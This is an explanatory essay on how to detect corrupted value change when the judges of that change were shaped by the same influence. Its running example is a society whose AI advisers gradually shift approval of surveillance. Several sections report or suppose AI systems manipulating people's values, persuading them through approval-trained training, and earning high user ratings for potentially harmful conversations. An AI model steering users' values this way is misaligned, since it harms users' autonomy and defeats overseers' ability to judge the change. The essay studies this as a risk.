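# Detecting corrupted value change when everyone's judgment has changed too

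## What happens when values and the judges of values change together

A value change is a lasting change in what a person or group cares about or judges to be good. People go through many such changes, for example when they grow up, have children, emigrate, or lose or find a religion. Some are for the better and some for the worse, and usually somebody can tell which, whether a friend, a parent, or the same person ten years later. This check fails when the influence that changed the values has also changed the judgment of everyone who might assess the result, because the change would then look fine to all of them whether it was good or bad.

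The problem belongs to ethics, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of personal autonomy. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, also work on it because a single AI system can now advise a very large number of people at once.

### Values, beliefs and passing moods

The word "lasting" excludes temporary shifts in priorities. Psychologists distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes slowly over years, from the priorities active during a single decision. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found a shift in those momentary priorities. In the study, 200 American adults advised people facing real dilemmas and filled in a standard values questionnaire after each of three dilemmas. For the second dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude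 or Gemini, under instructions that named no values and forbade the chatbot to recommend anything. The others read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with the readers, those who talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to their ties to other people, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the next dilemma, the difference had nearly disappeared. A shift this brief could affect a decision made at the time, but it is not a value change.

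A change of factual belief is not a change of values either, though the two can produce the same behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI assistant might persuade this person that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species, a false belief that a walk through the forest could correct. Or the assistant might leave the person's factual beliefs alone and pressure them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, which a walk through the forest would not correct.

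The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Old Folks See Culture Change* that further experience and thought may repair damaged beliefs, but if our deep values change, "we won't want to change them back."

Values and the people who judge them can change together without any wrongdoing. *Choosing for changing selves I*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, starts from the decision whether to have a child. Someone who expects parenthood to change what they value must decide now whether to go by their current values or the ones they will hold as a parent. The future parent may well endorse the choice, but the choice helped shape the values behind that endorsement, so the endorsement is weaker evidence that the choice was right than it seems.

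### When no outside judge remains

An evaluator here is any person, group or AI system whose judgment someone uses to decide whether a value change was good. There are usually several, and they relate to the change in different ways.

Suppose a young man joins a cult, hands over his savings and stops seeing his friends. He tells his sister that he has never thought so clearly. His approval counts for little, because the cult changed his judgment along with his values. His sister may be wrong about the group, but she never went to the meetings, so the cult did not shape the judgment behind her objection.

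Hanson lists more ordinary changes that took place within one lifetime, including a big increase in the attention people expect parents to give their children. Few people, if any, could judge whether this was an improvement, because parents, teachers, paediatricians and novelists have all absorbed the new standard from the same surroundings. Hanson complains that nobody seems to be in charge of choosing such changes beforehand or evaluating them afterwards. Older people who remember being taught otherwise are partly in the sister's position, but many of them have changed along with everyone else, and once the rest die, nobody will be left in that position. The change may still have been good. Hanson suspects that much recent cultural change is harmful drift, but the same list includes greater acceptance of homosexuality and stronger norms against racist language, which many readers will consider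 clear progress.

A value change is corrupted if it is for the worse, or if it came about in a way that deprives it of authority. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters and why. Corruption is shared when the influence behind the change has also changed every evaluator in use. Shared corruption is hard to detect because good influences can reach everyone too, so a society that has learned something and a society in shared corruption will both report that they used to be wrong and now see better.

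### The monitoring case

An invented example makes the proposed remedies easier to compare. Nearly everyone in a society consults the same AI advisers about work, health, family quarrels and politics. Over thirty years, the share of adults who approve of continuous monitoring of private conversation rises from 20% to 80%. Almost everyone who changed their mind is glad they did.

This could be progress. Perhaps monitoring has made it much harder to beat a spouse or a child in secret, and people who used to prize privacy in the abstract came to see that it had been protecting abusers. It could also be corruption. Perhaps the advisers slightly favored safety over privacy in millions of conversations a day, until people stopped saying things that a listener might flag and forgot what such talk was good for. The figures are the same under both explanations, and people are equally glad of the change.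 We cannot tell from the case as described which explanation is true, so a useful check would have to find something that differs between them.

Using the AI advisers as evaluators doesn't help much, because they learned from what people in that society write and so probably approve as well. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes such a loop: AI systems learn values from human data, influence the people who use them, and then learn from the influenced opinions. The paper reports sudden, sustained drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after the release of new GPT versions, which fits the loop. Its hypothesis is that a population will converge on false beliefs, and extending that to values requires a small further inference.

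The 20% who still disapprove are not an obvious substitute for the sister either. Most of them have lived with the same advisers for the same thirty years. Some may have held out because they judge well and others because they dislike change of any kind, and we can't tell the two groups apart by their disapproval.

Nobody has observed anything on the scale of this case, but its ingredients exist. In an experiment with 53 people, short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted moral judgments for at least two weeks (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*). Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use, searching 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand value judgments over to the AI, or replace the user's decisions with the AI's. For each of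 these harms, fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential, and most of those concerned personal life rather than anything like surveillance policy. But conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of approving ratings from users than the baseline, so a company that used customer satisfaction to steer its advisers would not detect the problem that way.

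### Where the question came from

People have long worried about brainwashing and cultural decline. Much of the version that concerns AI comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI safety, who set it out in a series of 2018 posts on the internet forum LessWrong.

Dai started from a known weakness of machine-learning systems. A system tends to do well on inputs that resemble its training examples, but it can fail badly when the inputs differ from them, which researchers call distributional shift. It can fail even worse on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has tuned to make it go wrong. Dai argued that human values also formed in a narrow range of circumstances, and that there is no reason to expect them to lead to sensible judgments far outside it. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch it off?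 What if the player saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies elsewhere? People developed their intuitions without facing such questions, and they can't simply play it safe when nobody knows which option is safe.

From there Dai argued that even well-meaning AI could corrupt human values. An AI system might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up. In trying to find out what people like most, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples against them, and it might find something like a much stronger version of social media addiction. It might also answer an honest request for moral arguments with one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation would be worse, because attack is easier than defence. A manipulator can easily test whether the target has accepted the new values,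 but defenders have no good test for telling manipulation apart from useful discussion.

Some readers thought the parallel with machine learning was too strong. One pointed out that people can reason explicitly as well as react, and that explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But they can also go wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons their way to what they already wanted to believe. Dai made a similar point about groups. The people an AI system learns from could all become corrupted in the same direction, so the system should not wait for them to contradict one another before it treats their judgments as possibly corrupted.

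Lukas Finnveden, another writer on AI risk, later described the consequence for ethics, which has few objective standards of correctness. Finnveden has opinions about which ways of deliberating deserve trust, but does not assume that someone who had deliberated badly for a long time would share them. Even a person who reasons conscientiously for years can reach bad conclusions and still approve of the reasoning that led to them.

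*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats*, a January 2024 memo by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, precisely defines the extreme form of this problem. A value system is bad for a person if it is at most 1% as good as the values they would reach through a perfect process of reflection. It is viral if merely considering it would, with a probability above one half, make them adopt it permanently. A trap is a value system that is both bad and viral. The thresholds are stipulated and nobody can run the perfect process, so the definition can't identify a trap in practice. It does show a trade-off, since people who refuse to consider new value systems will probably miss the good ones, while people who consider everything will eventually consider a trap.

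Dai still regards the matter as open. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai's November 2025 list of neglected problems in AI risk, includes the corrupting effect of power that AI might give people, and AI's manipulation of humans, whether intentional or not. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai also suggests that defending against AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy (the question of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well), which may take at least several decades. Others are more hopeful, and Dai has argued with the AI researcher Paul Christiano over how well people could recover.

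### Detecting a change, judging it, and responding

People discussing this subject tend to conflate three questions that call for different evidence: whether anything has changed, whether the change was for the worse, and what anyone should do about it.

In the monitoring case, the rise from 20% to 80% does not by itself show whether values changed, or by how much. Some of those people may have learned that monitoring systems leak less than they feared, which is a change in their beliefs about risk rather than their values. Some of the rise may come from the young replacing the old, so that society's values moved further than any individual's did. And without the survey from thirty years earlier, people would have to rely on their memories of what they used to think, which the same influence may have affected.

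It is harder to tell whether values have improved or worsened than whether they have changed. An accurate record of past opinion can show that people now disagree with their predecessors, but moral progress produces such disagreement as regularly as decline does. For example, a record of what slaveholders thought in 1800 would show that people now disagree with them, even though values have improved in that respect.

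What to do is a separate question, because it depends on the harm each option could cause. Someone unsure whether the new approval of monitoring is corrupt might still want to postpone any step that would be hard to undo, such as making private channels technically impossible. Even someone quite sure that it is corrupt might hesitate to reverse it if the only effective means were another campaign of persuasion by the same advisers. Blocking all value change would also be harmful, because it would preserve whatever a society currently has wrong. Nora Ammann, in the essay series *The Value Change Problem*, counts such blocking as a failure in its own right, since AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

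One reader of Dai's posts doubted that there was anything to look for. The reader argued that if people can never recognise that their values have misfired, the problem has no solution, and if they can, their values as a whole did not misfire. This argument has force against a single judge at a single moment, but much less against a population spread over time and place, because some people can see errors that others miss, as the sister of the young man in the cult does. The proposed checks try in different ways to ensure that somebody or something can still see such errors.

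Archived snapshots are unaltered records of past values, kept for comparison with later ones. A language model trained only on text from before the advisers could serve as one. A Ulysses contract binds one's later self against a change of mind foreseen in advance. For example, a law passed before the advisers arrived might require a long delay before any vote on monitoring. Reference populations are groups that did not undergo the influence. *Baseline Drift*, a short story about medicine from Asimov Press, depicts the trouble that follows once nobody can say what a normal human outcome looks like. In parallel reflection processes, several groups work out separately what they should value, so that one bad argument cannot mislead them all. The 2024 memo describes a hypothetical in which a hundred such designs run in different parts of the universe. Preserving cultural diversity keeps many ways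 of life going, in the hope that some people will still hold the standards that others have dropped.

The remaining proposal is to judge a value change by its causal history, the sequence of influences and choices that led people to hold the value. Monitors would need to find out whether those people could have slowed, stopped or redirected the shift while it was happening.

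## What makes a value change a corruption

Investigators in the monitoring case could have records of every conversation with the advisers, honest surveys from each of the thirty years, and exact figures for abuse before and after, and still disagree about whether the new approval of monitoring was corrupt, because they could mean different things by "corrupt". Philosophers have at least four accounts of what makes a value change a corruption, and whether a change counts as one can depend on which account is used.

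The abolition of slavery is a good second test. Most people today are more certain that abolition was an improvement than they are of any philosophical theory, so an account that classifies it as a corruption has a serious problem.

### Values that are correct whatever anyone thinks

On the first account, a value change is a corruption if it moves people away from values that are correct independently of anyone's attitudes. Belief in such values is called realism about value. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines it as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires, feelings of approval and considered judgments. The attitudes people would have after further reflection make no difference either. A realist who thinks slavery is wrong thinks it would still be wrong if everyone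 reflected on it for a thousand years and approved.

This gives the natural verdict on abolition. The slaveholders of 1780 were mistaken, even though they would have rejected the correction. In the monitoring case, whether the change is a corruption depends on whether privacy matters as much as people used to think. A sound moral argument that it does would be evidence of corruption. So would a sign that people changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the truth. For example, the company behind the advisers might have made them favor safety because it feared lawsuits, which has no bearing on how much privacy matters.

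The hardest case for this account is the origin of human values in general. Street argues that natural selection greatly influenced them. Creatures that saw a reason to protect their offspring left more descendants than creatures that saw a reason to attack them, and people in most cultures now judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If selection had no connection with moral truth, most of our values are probably mistaken. A realist could answer that selection favored ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific claim, since biologists can explain the same judgments by their effects on survival and reproduction. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative. But if the argument is even roughly right, a realist can't assume that the values people held before the advisers arrived were a sound baseline.

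### Whether values can be wrong by their own standard

Street answers the dilemma by giving up realism and letting truths about value depend on our attitudes. That seems to leave little room for corruption. A reader of Wei Dai's 2018 posts raised this problem by comparing people to image classifiers. A classifier goes wrong when its labels differ from the ones people would give, but it's unclear what a person's values could differ from. If those values are themselves the standard, they can't be misaligned with it. Even if someone's values ranked two utterly alien situations at random, the reader argued, people could call the ranking wrong only by the standard of other values.

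Dai replied that values start to behave randomly far from the circumstances in which they formed, and that it seems wrong to treat random behaviour as somebody's real values. Dai had no definitive test for which values are arbitrary, but thought some comparisons were clear. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than a value that appeared because a cosmic ray hit the person's brain. Dai also suggested that people apply their values to a mental picture of the world, which can be wrong. For example, many ineffective charities may survive by exploiting the part of the mind that estimates how much a donation helps.

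The reply succeeds because people have many values and can use some of them to criticise others. A donor to a useless charity also wants to help, and by that standard the gift was a mistake. The objection still applies to a creature with one simple goal, and it may also apply to a person whose values have all shifted together, leaving no unchanged value by which to criticise the others.

### What a person would value after ideal reflection

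The second account turns this kind of self-criticism into a theory, on which a value change is a corruption if it takes a person away from what they would value after ideal reflection. This account is based on idealizing subjectivism, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, the person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The words "and because" distinguish this view from realism. A realist can agree that ideal reflection would lead everyone to the right values, but thinks those values are right independently of the reflection, while an idealizing subjectivist thinks they are right because reflection would lead to them.

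On this account, evidence that a value depends on something the person would disown is evidence of corruption. Carlsmith describes a man who cares about his puppy's happiness, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot, and a woman who doesn't realize that her passion for a cause comes from a wish to impress a friend. Both would change their minds if they knew. The equivalent in the monitoring case would be people who withdrew their approval when they learned how the advisers had influenced them.

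The account probably gets abolition right too, since many slaveholders would have condemned slavery if they had vividly understood what they were doing and reasoned consistently about it. But a slaveholder who understood everything and still didn't care would have made no mistake by his own standards. If he later became an abolitionist, an idealizing subjectivist could not call that an improvement over the man he had been.

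Like ideal reflection, brainwashing is a procedure that gives a person new values, so something has to distinguish the ideal procedures from the rest. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. Beforehand, the novel looks like brainwashing to them, but afterwards they would think it had opened their eyes. Should the altruist's ideal reflection include reading it?

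Giving the person full information is one way to specify the procedure without consulting anyone's attitudes, but a mind able to hold full information would be very strange. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whose favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors for reasons no human could follow. It is unclear why that creature's preferences should have authority over his. The values it reached might also depend on the order in which it learned things, so the procedure could have many possible results and no basis for choosing between them.

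One could instead let people choose the procedure by their actual attitudes. But people disagree about how to reflect as well as what to value, and some would choose badly, for example by locking in their current beliefs early. Appealing to what they would choose if they were more idealized makes the account circular, like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle the matter by a vote under the best rule. A person's approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough either, because a competent brainwasher could also produce that approval.

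One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested changing values in small steps, with people at each step approving the next, but conceded that this doesn't help much once the most obvious problems are fixed. It would give little protection in the monitoring case, where people moved in small steps for thirty years and were glad of nearly all of them.

Carlsmith responds by tolerating a good deal of indeterminacy and accepting that people must partly choose which reflective processes to trust. Some verdicts are still firm. For example, none of his remotely plausible ideal selves wants to devote a life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake. Ideal selves are much less likely to all agree on whether a society should give up some privacy for some safety.

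### Ideal selves who disagree

In *Too many cooks* (2022), the philosopher Alex Horne argues that each of us has many possible ideal selves who disagree about what to do. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness and good relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information and faultless reasoning, she might become a conservationist, a green-technology investor or an eco-terrorist. The conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would be disgusted by the conservationist's comfort, even though neither has made an error.

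Horne rejects giving authority to the ideal self who most resembles Greenie as she is now. The reason for idealizing was that people are often mistaken about what they want, so resembling the current self is no merit in itself. Horne also considers a vote among the ideal selves, which might favor the moderate ones, but real people could hardly work out the result. Horne eventually proposes that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self to treat as an authority.

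That may suit Greenie when she is choosing a career. It is much less reassuring under shared corruption, because the people choosing are the ones whose judgment has changed. The citizens in the monitoring case could pick ideal selves who love monitoring.

More reflection might not bring people's views closer together either. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, compares reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that, if moral realism is false, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to lead to the same conclusions. Even people who agree that only pleasure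 matters can disagree about which experiences are best.

### Traps and the perfect process

The January 2024 memo on traps, *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, avoids these difficulties by stipulating a "perfect" reflective process as its standard. It defines good value systems alongside bad and viral ones. A good value system is at least half as good for a person as the values that process would lead them to.

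That leaves a wide gap between good value systems and traps, which must be at most 1% as good. Someone who went from the best values to ones 40% as good would have lost a great deal without falling into a trap, and so would someone who held terrible values for forty years and then gave them up. The new approval of monitoring could easily be a corruption without being a trap.

The memo describes the perfect process as one that an outside observer of our universe would agree had gone well. A society whose members share a corruption has no such judge. The description leaves open whether the observer would be recognising independent moral truths or the outcome of ideal reflection, so the definitions fit either of the first two accounts.

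One reader of the memo proposed a test that people could use without a perfect process. They would consider a new value system only if it endorses continuing to listen to others. This would exclude the crudest traps, but the reader suspected that sneakier ones would get through.

### What the earlier person would accept

On the third account, a value change is a corruption if the person, before it began, would have rejected the new values on hearing an accurate description of them. This account doesn't require moral truths or vastly superhuman intelligence, and the evidence is comparatively easy to get, since one can ask people in advance or record what they thought. In the monitoring case, only 20% approved at the start, so the change looks corrupt. It would look corrupt even if monitoring had saved thousands of children.

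Abolition is the hardest case for this account, and for any other that treats earlier values as decisive. Most slaveholders of 1780 would have rejected an accurate description of what their descendants now believe about slavery. If their rejection is decisive, abolition corrupted the societies that went through it. By the same reasoning, any moral progress would count as corruption if the people who were wrong beforehand were confident in their views.

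A defender might answer that enslaved people in 1780 could judge slavery as well as slaveholders could, and did not need later generations to tell them what was wrong with it. This is a good answer, and it shows that the verdict depends heavily on whose earlier judgment counts, but it works only where the victims can speak. Forethought points out that much past progress came from groups who protested and organised on their own behalf, which chickens can't do. If a future society gives up factory farming, it won't be able to support that change by citing the victims' earlier objections.

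Another defence is to ask what the slaveholder would have accepted after hearing the arguments and learning the facts. That is a better question, but it returns us to the second account and the problem of deciding which arguments he should hear and in what order.

The account can also miss corruption. People who would have rejected the final result may accept every small change along the way, so comparing current values with last year's might miss a corruption that a comparison with those of thirty years ago would reveal. Some people would also knowingly accept a bad change. For example, a thrill-seeker might agree in advance to an experience that leaves them caring about nothing else.

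### A defective process, whatever the result

On the fourth account, a value change is a corruption if the process that produced it was defective, even if the new values are good. One proposed standard for a sound process is that the person could have slowed, stopped or redirected the change.

Another possible test is whether the process would have worked for any content. If a fiery speaker could have convinced the crowd of anything, their believing this particular thing is weak evidence for it. Carlsmith discusses this test and sees problems with it in both directions. People tend to become attached to their home town whichever town it is, and few would call that brainwashing. And some manipulative ideas might work only because of their particular content.

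The 2024 memo expresses the hope that researchers will eventually understand brains well enough that they might distinguish a person who followed an argument that seemed sound from one in whom an idea triggered some exploitable flaw. AI researchers already work on the similar problem of detecting when a neural network has scored well for an abnormal reason, such as tricking the system that scores it. A reader doubted that anyone could list in advance the valid ways of coming to hold a value, and suggested measuring whether the change could be reversed.

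On this account, monitoring should focus on what the advisers did rather than on how many people are pleased. The hardest case for the account is a good result reached through a bad process, as in some examples of abolition. As Forethought notes, many countries abolished slave trading and ownership under pressure from Britain, and pressure to conform outwardly often eventually changes what people believe. If the ruling class of such a country came to condemn slavery only because defending it had begun to hurt their interests, the process was poor and, on this account, their new value was corrupted.

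That sounds absurd, but a defender can say that the defect takes away the change's authority but doesn't make the value false. The grandchildren of those rulers could examine slavery for themselves and condemn it for good reasons. This reply seems right, although it relies on one of the other accounts to explain why slavery was wrong all along.

The two explanations of the monitoring case could also both be true. The advisers may have pushed people towards safety, and monitoring may have prevented enough abuse to be worth the loss of privacy. A realist could then regard the change as an improvement that people reached partly by luck. Someone who judges by process would still call it corrupted and would want people to reconsider the question without the advisers' influence, even if they were likely to reach the same answer.

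## Why approval by the changed judges is weak evidence

Almost everyone who came round to monitoring is glad they did, but there is a simple argument that their approval counts for very little in favor of the change. If it counted heavily, we could use cheap surveys instead of trying to settle disputes that may never end about what makes a change corrupt.

The argument has two premises. First, approval is evidence that a change was sound (not corrupted) only if people are more likely to approve of sound changes than corrupt ones. Second, when corruption is shared, people are almost as likely to approve of a corrupt change as a sound one, because the influence that gave them the new value also gave them the standard they judge it by. If both are true, people who might share a corruption learn almost nothing from their own approval.

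### How much an approval is worth

The first premise follows from probability theory. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Under Bayes's theorem, we should multiply the odds we gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio to get our new odds.

Suppose a society's evaluators approve 80% of sound changes and 20% of corrupt ones. Their approval has a likelihood ratio of 4, so someone who began with even odds that a change was sound should move to 4 to 1, or 80%. Now suppose they still approve 80% of sound changes but also approve 78% of corrupt ones. The ratio falls to about 1.03, and the same person should move only from 50% to 50.6%. Their approval is now weak evidence because they approve corrupt changes almost as often as sound ones.

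| Share of corrupt changes that evaluators approve | Likelihood ratio of approval | Credence in soundness after approval | Credence in soundness after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.00 | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.60 | 62% | 29% |
| 78% | 1.03 | 50.6% | 48% |
| 95% | 0.84 | 46% | 80% |

In the last row, approval counts slightly against the change, so disapproval would count in its favor. This could happen if the corrupting influence produced enthusiasm more reliably than good reasons do. The high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found for potentially harmful conversations are a small real example.

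The argument doesn't show that the change was corrupt. When the ratio is 1.03, someone who was 90% confident that monitoring was an improvement should stay at about 90%, and someone who was 10% confident should stay at about 10%. Neither can use the survey to settle their disagreement.

The approval of millions counts for little more than this, because under shared corruption their mistakes have the same source. Once we know that the advisers have persuaded a few thousand typical citizens, we would expect the next million to approve whether or not the change was corrupted. If evaluators made their mistakes independently, we could multiply their ratios, and about 55 approvals with a ratio of 1.03 would be as strong evidence as one with a ratio of 4.

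The second premise depends on how often corruption spreads to the judges. Suppose 5% of corrupt changes also corrupt the evaluators, who approve 78% of those changes and 20% of other corrupt changes. Approval still raises our confidence that a change was good from 50% to about 78%, so it would make sense to keep trusting friends who say we have changed for the better. If half of corrupt changes also corrupt the evaluators, approval raises our confidence only to 62%.

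There is some reason to expect AI to raise that share. Dai's point that manipulators can easily measure their success applies to developers too. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from before ChatGPT's release, estimates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute training chats, each followed by a report of the person's opinions. Training a system to explain things correctly is harder than training it to persuade, because experts have to check the explanations. A reader of the essay added that this difference is greatest in philosophy, where people can report being persuaded as easily as anywhere else but have little idea what makes an answer correct. A developer who trains on approval may therefore raise people's approval of bad arguments along with good ones.

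The same essay gives reasons for doubt. Our ancestors presumably faced strong selection against being easy to manipulate, political canvassing has very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. This is good evidence that brief contact with a stranger's message rarely changes people much, but weaker evidence about an adviser someone talks to every day, whom the essay compares to an opinionated and charismatic spouse. Even short conversations produced the lasting shifts that Teng and colleagues measured.

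### Testing a faculty by its own results

Epistemologists have studied a similar, more general problem. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how we could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many were true, but we would need perception to check them. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I could check by looking, or I could set up a camera, but someone would have to look at the photographs. Even a 97% pass rate would depend on the perception we were trying to test.

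Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circular reasoning because the conclusion, that perception is reliable, doesn't appear among the premises. The premises are only about things like goldfinches, but a person who accepts them already trusts perception in practice.

Alston thinks such arguments still have some worth. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that their eyes are reliable, they can be justified in believing the premises, and the argument can pass that justification on to the conclusion. But it can't rationally convince someone who really doubts perception, since that person would reject the premises. In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes, Alston concedes that crystal-ball gazers could defend their practice in the same way. Learning that a source can be used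 to support its own reliability if it is reliable therefore doesn't help us tell whether it is.

The encyclopedia also describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who believes her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. She notes that the gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and records a match. After many matches, she infers that the gauge is reliable. She would have recorded a match every time even if the gauge were stuck, so her perfect record has a likelihood ratio of 1.

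Citizens in the monitoring case could easily reason like Roxanne. They could list every value they had changed in thirty years, find on reflection that nearly every change was for the better, and conclude that their judgment had been improving. On Alston's argument, they may be justified in this conclusion if their judgment is good. But they would have reached the same conclusion if their judgment were bad, so the exercise doesn't help anyone find out which it is.

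Some philosophers turn this complaint into a condition on knowledge, called sensitivity: a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A follower who trusts a guru because the guru claims to be trustworthy fails the condition, since a fraud would claim the same. The condition is controversial, partly because it seems to rule out some ordinary knowledge gained by induction. The likelihood argument doesn't depend on it, because we can work out how much a piece of evidence should change our confidence without deciding what knowledge is.

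### When corruption is only partial

Real influences probably change some parts of a person's judgment and leave others alone, though the argument so far has treated judgment as a single thing that either changes or doesn't. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that if our eyesight were unreliable at random, we would notice, because we would have masses of contradictory beliefs. Systematically unreliable eyesight might give us no such warning. Similarly, advisers that distorted people's values haphazardly would probably create contradictions, but advisers that favored safety a little in every conversation might not.

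We can look for contradictions between people's intuitions and their explicit reasoning. A woman might argue fluently for monitoring but lower her voice whenever she quarrels with her husband at home. She says yes in the survey, but her behaviour suggests that part of her still does not accept monitoring. If many people behaved like this, and people rarely did so after sound changes, their behaviour would be evidence, missed by the survey, that this change was unsound.

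People's intuitions often conflict with their reasoning even after a sound change in values. Someone brought up to find homosexuality disgusting may go on feeling disgust for years after correctly concluding that there is nothing wrong with it. The conflict doesn't show whether the intuition or the reasoning is right, so we need some other reason to side with one of them. Checking for such conflicts also fails if people don't notice them, and psychologists have found that people often miss changes in their own attitudes.

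Both may err in the same direction, and Wei Dai has pointed out that one can also be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai thinks the check often protects people from manipulation by other people, though it may have failed in the cases of Nazism and cults. Dai doubts that it would hold up against an AI that searched much harder for weaknesses. Given enough time and discussion with well-meaning people, people might eventually reach correct judgments through explicit reasoning, but Dai suspects that this may be true only of the small fraction who are especially good at it.

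Partial corruption therefore makes approval somewhat more informative than in the worst case. If evaluators' remaining sound judgment leads them to approve 60% of corrupt changes instead of 78%, their approval raises a credence from 50% to 57%. A credence of 57% is still a poor basis for an irreversible decision about private conversation.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Parents, schools and native languages shaped how every evaluator judges, and we chose almost none of them. If that were enough to discount someone's approval, we would have to discount everyone's, including that of the people who find this argument convincing. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2018) describes the general worry that many of our beliefs seem to depend on where we were born or how our parents raised us, which has no bearing on whether the beliefs are true. If such influences are everywhere and we should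 believe things only because of evidence and arguments, then we are irrational in much of what we believe, which seems absurd.

But under the likelihood argument, an evaluator's approval isn't weak evidence just because something influenced it. Schooling strongly influences which sums a child accepts as correct, and it makes the child far more likely to accept correct sums than incorrect ones. An influence weakens approval as evidence only if it would have produced that approval whether or not the change was sound. We have reason to suspect this when an adviser's makers trained it to please, but no comparable reason to suspect it of most arithmetic teaching.

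A specific reason for doubt is also different from the mere possibility of error. If a pilot learns that the cabin is short of oxygen, she has a reason to distrust her fuel calculation, and repeating it in the same cabin won't remove that reason. Merely remembering that people sometimes make mistakes doesn't seem to put her in the same position.

Schoenfield (2022) argues that someone who is simply trying to have accurate beliefs can't defend this natural distinction, because they can't justify lowering their confidence in response to some doubts but not others. Schoenfield takes this to support a radical permissivism, on which someone who faces a doubt about their own reliability may rationally give up the belief in question but doesn't have to.

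If Schoenfield is right, citizens who hear about the advisers' bias may rationally go on approving of monitoring, so the argument may not show that they should stop. But their approval would be no better as evidence for someone else, such as a foreign government using the survey to help decide whether to adopt the same policy. That government would still need to know how often people would approve of such a change if it were corrupt.

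Another difference between general scepticism and the monitoring case matters more in practice. We cannot check perception without relying on it. Alston calls such a source basic, meaning that any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from it. The judgment of people who have talked to the advisers for thirty years is not basic in this sense. Some people who lived before the advisers or elsewhere left records, so there may be evidence that the advisers did not influence.

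### Whether people recover from bad ideas

Approval would also be stronger evidence if corruption wore off. Suppose half the evaluators who would at first have approved of a corrupt change have recovered thirty years later. They would then approve of 39% of corrupt changes instead of 78%, and their approval would raise a credence of 50% to about 67%. If almost nobody recovers, approval after thirty years is hardly stronger evidence than approval after one.

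Dai and Paul Christiano disagreed about this in 2021. Christiano had proposed that AI systems could one day handle economic and military competition for people, who could then work out what they want at their own pace. Dai asked how much of the future's potential value we should expect to lose because people deliberate badly, for example by never "snapping out of" a bad idea or by having their AI systems lock it in. Dai's answer was over half. Christiano guessed about 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% from "hard" ones.

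Christiano saw little evidence that societies slide backwards permanently, and noted that many scenarios where they do depend on violence or insecure property. People who were safe and comfortable could change slowly by talking, refining their norms and raising new generations. Among the easy failures, Christiano worried most that people might make a poor view permanent before they had time to think better of it, and favored restricting some kinds of binding commitment to prevent this.

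Dai replied that nobody can observe permanent decline, because nobody can see the far future, but that serious decline was already visible. In local policy debates, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, several people close to Dai had become certain that the American presidential election had been stolen, and Dai could not talk them out of it. Dai suggested that people adopt beliefs partly to signal something about themselves, as they do with clothes, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions do. Competition between societies may have kept this drift in check in the past, and Dai asked what would correct it in future.

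Neither side had strong evidence. Dai's examples were only a few years old at the time, too recent to tell a lasting decline from a temporary one. The history Christiano appealed to is biased toward recoveries, which we know about because the people who recovered wrote about their former errors. A society that never recovered would not call itself corrupted, and if its values had spread to us, we wouldn't either. We would therefore find few examples of permanent corruption in the historical record even if it were common.

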